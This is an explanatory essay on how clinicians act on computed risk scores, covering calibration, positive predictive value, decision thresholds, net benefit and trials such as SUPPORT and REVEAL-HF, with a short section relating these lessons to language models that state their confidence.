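# How clinicians act on computed risk scores, and what this suggests for language models that state their confidence

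## What a clinical risk score says and how its accuracy is judged

A clinical risk score is a number, computed from a patient's data, that gives or corresponds to the probability that the patient has a disease or will come to some harm. Doctors use such scores to decide who needs an operation, a statin or closer monitoring on the ward. Risk scores were in use before clinics had computers. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' grading of patients before surgery, for example, dates from 1941 (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, *Perioperative risk scores*, 2024). Hospital software now recalculates many scores automatically and alerts staff when one rises too high. Medicine therefore has a long record of how people act on computed probabilities, and this record is newly useful because language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now put a probability on their own answers.

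Suppose a woman of 70 arrives in an emergency department with a fever and a racing pulse. Her doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders a blood culture. The software returns a risk of 20%. That figure has no definite meaning until someone specifies the event, the period and the kind of patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) specified all three when it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a real tool of this kind. The score gives the risk of having sepsis or progressing to it within 24 hours of assessment, for patients in whom a clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The FDA also warns against using the score as the sole basis for a judgement. The score is both diagnostic and prognostic, whereas many scores are only one or the other. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis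 or diagnosis*, a reporting guideline, defines a diagnostic probability as one about what is true of the patient now, and a prognostic probability as one about what will happen within a set time.

The 20% describes a group. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest how a doctor might explain such a number to a patient. For this woman, the explanation would be roughly "Of 100 people with your characteristics, we would expect 20 to have sepsis by tomorrow and 80 not to." Nobody knows whether she will be one of the 20. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, argue that she has no personal risk that a better score could reveal. She belongs to endlessly many groups, such as women of 70 with a fever and women of 70 with a fever and a normal blood pressure,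 and each group has its own frequency of sepsis. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Because of it, two sound scores that use different measurements can give her 20% and 35% without either containing a mistake.

A risk score also has statistical uncertainty because its developers had data from a limited number of patients. Some calculators show this uncertainty as an interval around the estimate, but most models give only a single figure. Riley and colleagues give the example of CRASH, a tool for brain injuries, which puts one hypothetical patient's risk of a bad outcome at 59%, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%.

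### Probabilities, points and alerts

To build a score, researchers collect the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know, and look for the combination of measurements that best separates those outcomes. The traditional method is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the event, the x's are the patient's measurements, and the b's are weights that the computer chooses to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. If the right-hand side adds up to −1.39 for the woman with the fever, her odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A blood result bad enough to add 1 to the sum would raise that to about 40%. Newer scores often replace the equation with a more flexible method. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike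 and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and takes up to 22 inputs. Many of the paper's authors are employees of the score's maker. With either method, the result reflects what happened to past patients at the hospitals that supplied the records, under the treatment those hospitals gave.

Equations are awkward to use at the bedside, so developers often round the weights to whole numbers that a nurse can add up. Rounding loses information and therefore some accuracy, according to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*. The total is also no longer a probability. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* points out that the predicted risks can't be tested without a separate table linking each total to a risk.

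The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the best-known points total in British hospitals, which has never had a probability attached. It gives up to 3 points for each of six observations (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature), depending on how far each is from normal, and adds 2 if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment. A patient can reach 5 by becoming newly confused (3 points) while on oxygen (2 points), or by being slightly off on five observations at once. Patients with the same total may not be in equal danger, and a 6 does not mean twice the danger of a 3. Guidance can describe the totals in words. In *Evaluating risk of severe illness or death in acute healthcare settings* (2025), from England's guideline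 body, NICE, a total of 0 with no other cause for concern means "very low risk", and clinicians may raise the level on their own judgement.

An alert carries less information than a score. It is a message that software sends when a score or a rule crosses a set value. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alerts that interrupt the clinician's work from those that sit on the screen as an icon. If the set value is 20%, a patient at 21% and a patient at 95% may set off the same message, and a patient at 19% sets off nothing. Ideally the set value is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Watson and colleagues also distinguish a test that a doctor orders for a patient already under suspicion from an alert that runs in the background on every patient,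 as the widely installed Epic Sepsis Model does. That distinction favors their own product, but it is real, as the arithmetic of rare events shows.

### Why a good score gives mostly false alarms

Patients on general wards seriously deteriorate at a rate of about 0.02 per patient-day, according to *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015). At that rate, about 20 of 1,000 ward patients would deteriorate on a given day. Suppose an early warning system flags 80% of those 20 and gives no alert for 90% of the other 980.

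| | Gets worse | Does not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *sensitivity* of the system is the share of patients with the event that it flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Its *specificity* is the share of patients without the event that it does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. A nurse who receives an alert does not yet know the outcome, and so needs the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that are followed by the event. The PPV here is only 16 of 114, or 14%, even though sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high. About six in seven alerts are false because patients without the event are so numerous that flagging 10% of them produces 98 false alerts, compared with 16 true ones.

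The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the event. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 200 will get worse, the same system flags 160 of those 200 and 80 of the others, for a PPV of 67%. The system itself has not improved. These figures assume that its sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new group, which they may not. Romero-Brufau and colleagues show that PPV depends heavily on specificity when events are rare. At a prevalence of 2% and a sensitivity of 99%, lowering the specificity from 99% to 96% halves the PPV, from about 66% to 33%.

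Plain accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly, is not a useful measure here. The system in the table is 89.8% accurate, but one that never sent an alert would be 98% accurate.

An early warning system with a low PPV can still be useful. Romero-Brufau and colleagues take the reciprocal of PPV, the *number needed to evaluate*, which is how many patients staff must check to find one who is really deteriorating. In the table, it is about seven. Checking seven patients may be worthwhile if each check takes two minutes and a missed patient could die, but probably isn't if each alert leads to a scan and a course of antibiotics.

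### Ranking patients and getting the probability right

*Discrimination* is a score's ability to rank patients who have the event above those who do not. Unlike sensitivity, specificity and PPV, it does not depend on where the hospital sets the cut-off. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the same as the "C-statistic" for yes-or-no events. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

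Romero-Brufau and colleagues think the AUROC is the wrong measure for early warning scores because it ignores how rare the event is. They compare two hypothetical scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93, but its PPV never gets above about 11%. The other has an AUROC of 0.88, but at one cut-off it reaches a PPV of 30% while catching 70% of cases, so it may well be the better one to install. In response to this kind of criticism, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that there are no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading, because it was only meant to measure ranking and it does so. Both groups hold that even a high AUROC can't settle whether a hospital should use a score.

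The AUROC also doesn't measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk will have the event. The next table, which also uses invented data, shows three scores for the same 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Have the event | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | all | 95% | 9.5% | 99% |
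| 200 | all | 90% | 9% | 95% |
| 200 | none | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 200 | none | 5% | 0.5% | 85% |
| 200 | none | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 4% | 90% |

All three scores rank every patient who has the event above every patient who does not, so each has a perfect AUROC of 1. But with a cut-off of 20%, score A flags exactly the 400 patients who have the event, score B flags nobody and score C flags everybody. Someone who knew about the error in B could correct it by multiplying by ten, without learning anything new about any patient. Conversely, a score that gave all 1,000 patients a 40% risk would be calibrated, since 40% of them have the event, but useless for telling patients apart.

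Statisticians check calibration at several levels of strictness, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) set out in *Calibration*. The loosest check compares averages. Score B predicts 40 events among the 1,000 patients and 400 occur, so its ratio of observed to expected events is 10, when it should be 1. The calibration intercept is a related measure with a target of 0, and negative values mean that the score overestimates risk. A score can pass this check even if its predictions are too extreme or too close to the average, which the *calibration slope* detects. The slope should be 1. With a slope of 0.5 and no error in the intercept, patients given 90% have the event 75% of the time, and patients given 10% have it 25% of the time. The *calibration curve* is a stricter check that plots the observed frequency against the stated probability over the whole range. For a well-calibrated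 score, it follows the diagonal. A precise curve requires many patients, and one suggested minimum is 200 with the event and 200 without.

Two single-number summaries are common in machine learning. *Expected calibration error* groups cases by stated probability, measures the gap between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. It depends on how the groups are drawn, and it does not show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. For example, if patients like the woman with the fever develop sepsis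 one time in five, stating 20% gives an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for stating 0% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

Even a perfect curve does not guarantee that the score is right for her. It shows that a fifth of all patients given a 20% risk have sepsis, but that group could be a mix of people whose risk is 5% and people whose risk is 35%. To rule that out, the stated risk would have to match the observed frequency for every combination of measurements, a standard that Van Calster and colleagues call utopian in the 2019 paper.

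A score that is well calibrated at one hospital is often poorly calibrated at another. A score developed at a university hospital with very sick patients will tend to overstate the risk at a hospital whose patients are less sick. *Calibration drift* is the loss of calibration over time, as patients, treatment or recording practices change after the score is developed.

### What people do with the output

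A risk score affects care only if someone responds to it. A clinician *overrides* an alert by dismissing it without doing what it suggests. This may be a good decision, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages and known exceptions among the reasons for it. *Alert fatigue* means that clinicians respond less to alerts because the alerts are numerous, repetitive or of little relevance. Newton and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly inferred this state of mind from overrides and response times. Overrides are a less reliable sign of fatigue if many of them are sensible.

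*Automation bias* is the opposite problem. People follow a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or miss what it missed (an omission error) when they would have done better unaided. Both terms are from the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes.

### Language models that state their confidence

A language model's stated confidence is the number or wording it produces to express how likely its answer is to be right. A simple prompt can elicit it. One in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) requests the confidence that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and nothing else. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects such numbers by prompting and grades them with the Brier score, as a statistician might grade a sepsis score. But builders fit a sepsis score to outcomes,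 whereas stated confidence is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model what confident writing looks like, but not how reliable such writing tends to be. The reference class is also less clear, since "90% sure" comes with no equivalent of the FDA's 24 hours and blood culture. In both cases, though, a person with their own opinion and limited time gets a probability from a machine and must decide whether to act. That is the main reason to think the clinical record might bear on language models. The record may also understate the problem, because a sepsis score is a bare number, while a chatbot gives its answer in fluent, assured prose. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the worry that such prose conveys more confidence than the output warrants, but says that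 none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

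## When a stated probability should change a decision

A doctor cannot decide whether to treat from a probability alone. Whether a 20% risk of sepsis justifies giving antibiotics to a woman with a fever depends on how much they would help her if she has sepsis and how much they would harm her if she does not. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer expressed this trade-off as a formula for the decision threshold, the probability above which treating is the better choice. The formula applies when the doctor must either treat or not treat and has no further test to order.

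Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. The patient may or may not have the disease, and the doctor may or may not treat, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a utility (a number for how good it is). Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it, again compared with no treatment. If the probability of disease is p, treating gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. It is the better choice when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

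pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and so

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose antibiotics give a patient with sepsis a benefit (B) of 9 units and do a patient without it 1 unit of harm (H). The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a risk of 20%, treating the woman has an expected gain of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 unit. At 10%, the expected benefit and harm cancel out, and at 5%, treatment has an expected loss of half a unit. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of B to H affects the threshold.

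The formula can also be used to infer a doctor's values from their threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that few clinicians do this calculation at the bedside, and suspect that unstated differences in threshold explain part of the wide variation in medical practice.

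### What a more accurate number is worth

Suppose the doctor first puts the woman's risk at 40%, and a better score then puts it at 25%. Both figures are above the 10% threshold for treatment, so she gets antibiotics either way. The second figure may be much more accurate, but it has no value for this decision.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from making the best possible use of it. This value is never negative, because one can always ignore the information, and it is zero if no possible result would change the choice. Suppose half the patients with a stated risk of 20% really have a risk of 35%, and the other half 5%. A doctor who can't tell them apart treats them all, for an average gain of 1 unit. A test that separated the two halves would let the doctor avoid treating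 the low-risk half, raising the average gain to 1.25 units. If a test instead split the same patients into groups at 25% and 15%, the doctor would still treat everyone, so the test would have no value here, however accurate it was. A trial can therefore find that a good risk estimate changed nothing even if no one misread it.

In a second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the argument to the choice between withholding treatment, testing first and treating at once. If a free, harmless test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the treatment threshold is still 10%, the test can change the decision only when the patient's risk is between about 1.4% and 33%. Below that range, even a positive result leaves the risk under 10%, and above it, even a negative result leaves the risk over 10%. Any cost or danger of testing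 narrows the range.

A wrong probability does harm when it puts the patient on the wrong side of the threshold. If the software gives 16% but only 8% of such patients have sepsis, treating has an expected loss of 0.2 units (0.08 × 9 − 0.92 × 1). The expected loss is larger, 0.6 units, if the software gives 8%, the true figure is 16%, and the doctor withholds treatment.

Cholesterol treatment in the United States is a real example of the first kind. American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and related disease exceeded 7.5%. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) calculate that this threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have an event is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not. They also cite evidence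 that the official calculator substantially overestimates risk, so clinicians who use it to follow the guideline will overtreat.

Miscalibration far from the threshold does not change this decision. A patient with a stated risk of 90% and a true risk of 60% should have the antibiotics in either case. Mishra and colleagues prove more generally that a score that ranks patients in the right order does as well as any rescaled version of itself if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. But hospitals often use one score for several decisions. If the ward also sends patients to intensive care at a risk of 75%, the same error would send this patient there when they should have stayed on the ward.

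### Net benefit

The same reasoning can grade a score, or an alert, over a whole group of patients. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the threshold at which a patient would opt for treatment and derive from it the *net benefit* of a prediction model. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the odds at the threshold, which equal H/B. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1/9, so the harm of nine needless treatments cancels out the benefit of one correct treatment.

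The early warning system described earlier flags 16 of the 20 ward patients who will get worse, along with 98 of the 980 who will not. The table compares the net benefit per 1,000 patients of treating every patient the system flags, treating everyone, and treating no one.

| Decision threshold | Treat at every alert | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.8 | −31.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.1 | −88.9 | 0 |
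| 20% | −8.5 | −225 | 0 |

The 5.1 means the system is as useful as one that found about five deteriorating patients per 1,000 and raised no false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, the hospital would do better to switch it off. The system is equally accurate in all three rows, which differ only in how serious a needless treatment is.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) presents one for 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy after a raised blood test result, 192 of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose men for biopsy was better than biopsying all of them once the threshold reached about 10%, and better than biopsying none up to about 90%. The researchers guessed that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, so they could favor the model without knowing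 any one man's preferences.

A miscalibrated score can be worse than having no score. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated large groups of patients and distorted their correct risks. At thresholds above the event rate, overestimation sometimes made a model worse than treating nobody, and at thresholds below the event rate, underestimation sometimes made it worse than treating everybody. Risks that were too close to the average lowered the net benefit but never made a model worse than treating everybody or nobody. In British general practice, where 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed cardiovascular disease within ten years, they found that a version of the American Framingham score overestimated risk and, at thresholds of around 20% and higher, was worse than treating nobody.

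### When ignoring an alert is rational

At a threshold of 20%, the early warning system does harm because only 14% of its alerts are true. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that, in general, net benefit is positive exactly when the positive predictive value (PPV) exceeds the threshold. Net benefit is positive when true positives exceed false positives × t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. Rearranged, this means that true positives make up more than a share t of all alerts. So a clinician who knows nothing about a patient beyond the alert should override it if its PPV is below the threshold for the action it recommends. Doing so every time is not careless, even though some of the patients will deteriorate. The threshold depends on the action, though, so a 14% chance may still justify a quick check at the bedside.

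Clinicians usually know something beyond the alert itself, so the best policy may be to override some alerts and obey others. Suppose the nurse recognizes 60 of the 114 alerts as the kind that a known, harmless cause sets off, and only one of those 60 patients gets worse. The other 54 alerts include 15 true ones, a PPV of 28%. At a threshold of 20%, where a correct treatment gains 4 units and a needless one loses 1, acting on all 114 alerts loses 34 units and ignoring them all gains nothing. Acting on only the 54 gains 21. This nurse overrides more than half of the alerts, including one that was true, and does better than a colleague who obeys every one. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that clinicians are making mistakes.

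The basic formula also leaves out the attention each alert takes. With a threshold of 10%, responding to one of the system's alerts has an average gain of about 0.4 units. If the interruption does more harm than that, because the nurse was preparing another patient's drugs, the alert is not worth having. If each interruption does c units of harm, the threshold that an alert's PPV has to exceed rises to (H + c)/(H + B). Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg describe a similar correction for the burden of using a model at all. Users decide how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtract the reciprocal from the net benefit. If they choose 100, they subtract 10 per 1,000 patients, which would make the 5.1 in the table negative. Neither correction fully accounts for a busy ward, where the burden of answering one alert depends on how many others are waiting.

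### One threshold does not fit every patient

H and B are value judgements, and patients differ about them. Djulbegovic and colleagues use the example of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. In a trial of people who had already had a clot and several months of treatment, 7.1% of those on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those who stayed on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. But the drug also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points.

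Here the risk concerns a future event, and the formula for diagnosis does not carry over directly. Everyone who takes the drug is exposed to its harm, and it prevents only some of the clots. Treatment is worthwhile if the risk of another clot, multiplied by the relative reduction, exceeds the added risk of bleeding, so the threshold is 4.8% / 0.81, or 5.9%. This assumes that a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot. Most patients regard it as about three quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For those at one extreme, who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, it is 0.3%. Two people with the same accurately stated risk of 3% can thus be right to make opposite choices. (Anyone who used recurrent clots both as the disease and as the harm to avoid would count them twice, and arrive at an absurd threshold of 83%.)

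An alert with a single fixed threshold can't account for such differences. Its designers have chosen one ratio of harms for everyone, whether or not they state it. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* states the ratio its threshold implies, in which the harm of a false alarm is about one eleventh of the benefit of a true one.

### Combining a score with what the clinician already knows

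The doctor who sees the woman with the fever has an opinion before the software gives its figure. The score's value to the doctor depends on how much it adds to that opinion, which can be more or less than the score is worth alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI that each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags based on independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, neither flag justifies treatment alone, but the two together do. If the AI has merely read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, however, its agreement adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 6.5%. A doctor who takes the second flag as confirmation will then treat the patient even though the expected harm exceeds the expected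 benefit.

The correct rule follows from Bayes' theorem, and Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give it in logarithms. In plain odds, it is:

new odds = own odds × P(result | disease, what the doctor knows) / P(result | no disease, what the doctor knows)

It is easy to forget that the value of an alert depends on what the doctor already knows. Suppose the doctor puts the woman's risk of sepsis at 20% because of her fever and racing pulse, and then an alert arrives. The alert goes off for 80% of all patients with sepsis and 10% of all patients without it, a ratio of 8, which would raise her risk from 20% to 67%. But the software also uses temperature and pulse. Among patients who look as ill as she does, it might go off for 90% of those with sepsis and 60% of those without. That ratio is only 1.5, so her risk rises to 27%.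 The absence of an alert would have been more useful, because it would have lowered her risk to about 6%, below the threshold for treatment.

If a doctor and a risk score each arrive at 20% from the same facts, the combined estimate is still 20%. If they used entirely separate facts, and the disease affects 2% of similar patients, the combined estimate is about 75%. A doctor with a well-calibrated score can start from its figure and adjust only for what it leaves out, such as something the patient has just said.

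Professionals do not find it easy to combine a stated probability with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI's probabilities. Judged against a panel of five experts, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its probabilities did not improve their average performance. The radiologists did better with the AI's help when it was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve their readings. To infer the cause, the researchers fitted a model of belief updating to the radiologists' answers. In the version that fit best, the radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own judgment, though both came from the same image. The first error alone would only have reduced the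 AI's benefit, but treating shared evidence as independent can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI.

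## Trials in which clinicians were given a risk estimate

The radiologists in that experiment were reading old X-rays, so their decisions affected no patient. Other researchers have tested risk estimates in ordinary care, giving them to clinicians for some patients or in some months and comparing the results with usual care. Two of the best-known trials found no effect, while others found large ones. A common explanation is that a risk estimate changes care only when it is tied to an action, but this fits some of the trials well and others badly.

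### Survival estimates that changed nothing

SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, aimed to make dying in hospital less drawn out and painful. Its researchers first observed the care of 4,301 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients preferred to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders in the two days before the patient died, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care.

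*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) then tested a remedy on 4,804 more patients and their doctors, randomized by specialty group. Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's estimated chance of surviving to each day of the next six months, along with predictions about CPR and later disability. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff to find out what the patient wanted and to get the doctor and patient talking. None of the five target outcomes improved. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

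| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, intervention to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want CPR | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

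Doctors may have become slightly better at knowing their patients' wishes, but the confidence interval just includes no change. Pain did not improve and may have worsened. The conversations that the nurse was there to encourage were hardly more common in the intervention group, where 40% of patients discussed their preferences about CPR, compared with 37% in the control group. Connors and colleagues concluded that more opportunities to talk may not be enough to change established practice, and that "more proactive and forceful measures may be needed."

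Another possible reason is that the doctors already knew roughly what the model predicted. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) reports that the model ranked patients no better than the doctors' own estimates did, and was only slightly better calibrated. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* (Zhong and Lynn) reports that, for 1,757 of the patients with advanced cancer, the doctors' and the model's estimates were on average virtually identical to actual survival at both two and six months.

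This explanation is incomplete, because a doctor can be right on average and wrong about many individual patients. Knaus and colleagues found that combining the model with the doctor's estimate gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the model alone, so each contained information the other lacked. Zhong and Lynn put more weight on habit. Where SUPPORT patients died correlated strikingly with the local supply of hospital beds, and Zhong and Lynn doubt that better information can do much to change such an entrenched "usual course of care".

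*Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports REVEAL-HF, a trial that tested giving clinicians a prognosis alone. It randomized 3,124 patients across the Yale New Haven Health System. For about half of them, clinicians using the patient's electronic record saw an estimate of the risk of death within a year and a risk category. In the alert group, 38.9% of patients either returned to hospital within 30 days or died within a year, compared with 39.3% in the usual-care group (P = 0.89). A rough calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% interval from about 4 percentage points better with the alert to 3 points worse, so a modest effect on outcomes remains possible. But the alert could only have helped patients by changing what clinicians did, and the groups did not differ significantly in heart failure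 drugs at discharge, implanted defibrillators or referrals to palliative care.

In Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022), a news report on the trial, Tariq Ahmad offers the explanation that "clinicians do not know what to do with this information." Ahmad thinks risk scores for heart failure will matter only if they come with recommendations based on the risk. According to the medical news site MDedge, Ahmad also acknowledged when presenting the results that many clinicians may pay little or no attention to alerts in the electronic record.

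Other details of the trial may help explain its result. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) notes that referrals to palliative care rose with predicted risk equally in both groups, so clinicians who never saw the risk estimate were already referring more of the patients whom the software put at high risk. Most of the estimates were also low, with about 74% of patients in the "low" or "very low" categories, where the risk of death was under 15%. The investigators concede that the trial was too small to detect a benefit limited to the few patients at high risk.

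### Chest pain and diabetes

Adding a recommendation to the risk estimate, as Ahmad proposed, had already failed in at least one trial. Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) studied 1,921 patients with acute chest pain at an urban teaching hospital. In alternating five-week periods, separated by two-week gaps, emergency doctors either had or did not have access to a risk estimate and a recommendation about where to send the patient. For patients already in the hospital, the information was provided again each day before morning rounds. It made no visible difference. Doctors admitted 52% of patients with the information and 51% without it, and sent 10% to the coronary care unit in both cases. Average stays were 4.9 days either way, and average costs were $7,822 with the information and $7,955 without it. Even patients at low risk of a heart attack, who had the most to gain from a recommendation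 to go home, got the same care whether or not doctors had the information.

Lee and colleagues suspected that their chest pain trial failed because the risk estimates were delivered on flowsheets and stickers, with no direct human contact. They may be right about that trial, but SUPPORT also failed, even though its nurse provided a great deal of human contact.

A smaller trial had a more mixed result. Hall, Jung and Leese (2003), in *Controlled trial of effect of documented cardiovascular risk scores on prescribing*, calculated the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease for 323 patients with type 2 diabetes at a hospital clinic. They wrote the score at the front of the notes for every second patient. The six doctors at the clinic did not know about the study, and both groups' notes contained the usual measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The score therefore only combined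 facts already in the notes, a calculation that busy doctors seldom did themselves.

In a pilot study, doctors changed blood pressure drugs for 16% of patients with a risk score in their notes and 10% of those without, and cholesterol drugs for 12% and 9%. Neither difference was significant. But among the 168 patients with a risk above 20%, those with a written score were more likely to be prescribed both kinds of drug (P < 0.02). Decision theory predicts this pattern, since a low score gives no reason to prescribe. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one subgroup of a pilot study. Patients with a score were no more likely to get a follow-up appointment within six months (24% in each group).

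### The Leeds abdominal-pain computer

One of the earliest successes was a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, which a group in Leeds first reported in 1972. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a standard form. The program compared them with the records of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries and used Bayes' theorem to find the most probable diagnosis.

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), Adams, Chan and colleagues installed a computer program for diagnosing abdominal pain at eight British centers. They compared 4,075 patients from before the installation with 12,662 from after it. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. The rate of operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell by almost half. The share of inflamed appendixes that had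 burst by the time of surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but there were so few that this could easily be chance (P = 0.34).

Because the study compared one period with another, some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the computer. Some also came from how the researchers counted. They scored a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of cases in which the first doctor gave no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Doctors who have to fill in a form are more likely to write something down. But firm, wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%, and better paperwork alone doesn't explain why fewer appendixes burst.

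The computer's effect is hard to isolate because it was introduced along with standard forms and, for some doctors, feedback on their own past accuracy. At four of the centers, Adams and colleagues divided the 112 doctors into groups that received different combinations of the three.

| What the doctors had | Accuracy of first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None of the three (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
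| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more at every hospital |

The forms alone produced 11 points of improvement, and adding the computer produced 8 more. If the groups were otherwise comparable, more than half of this combined gain came from making doctors collect the same information about every patient. Adams and colleagues warn against attributing all of the improvement to the computer. They think the whole package created a climate in which inexperienced doctors wanted to do the work properly.

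*Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), a review of the field, recommends that future work concentrate on forms and feedback rather than on the computer. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports a separate test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, in which the program was right 48% to 59% of the time and the clinicians 65%. In the eight-center study, the program's most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases that staff ran through it. A program less accurate than a doctor could still help if it made different mistakes, but a doctor in Scotland who simply deferred to it would have done worse.

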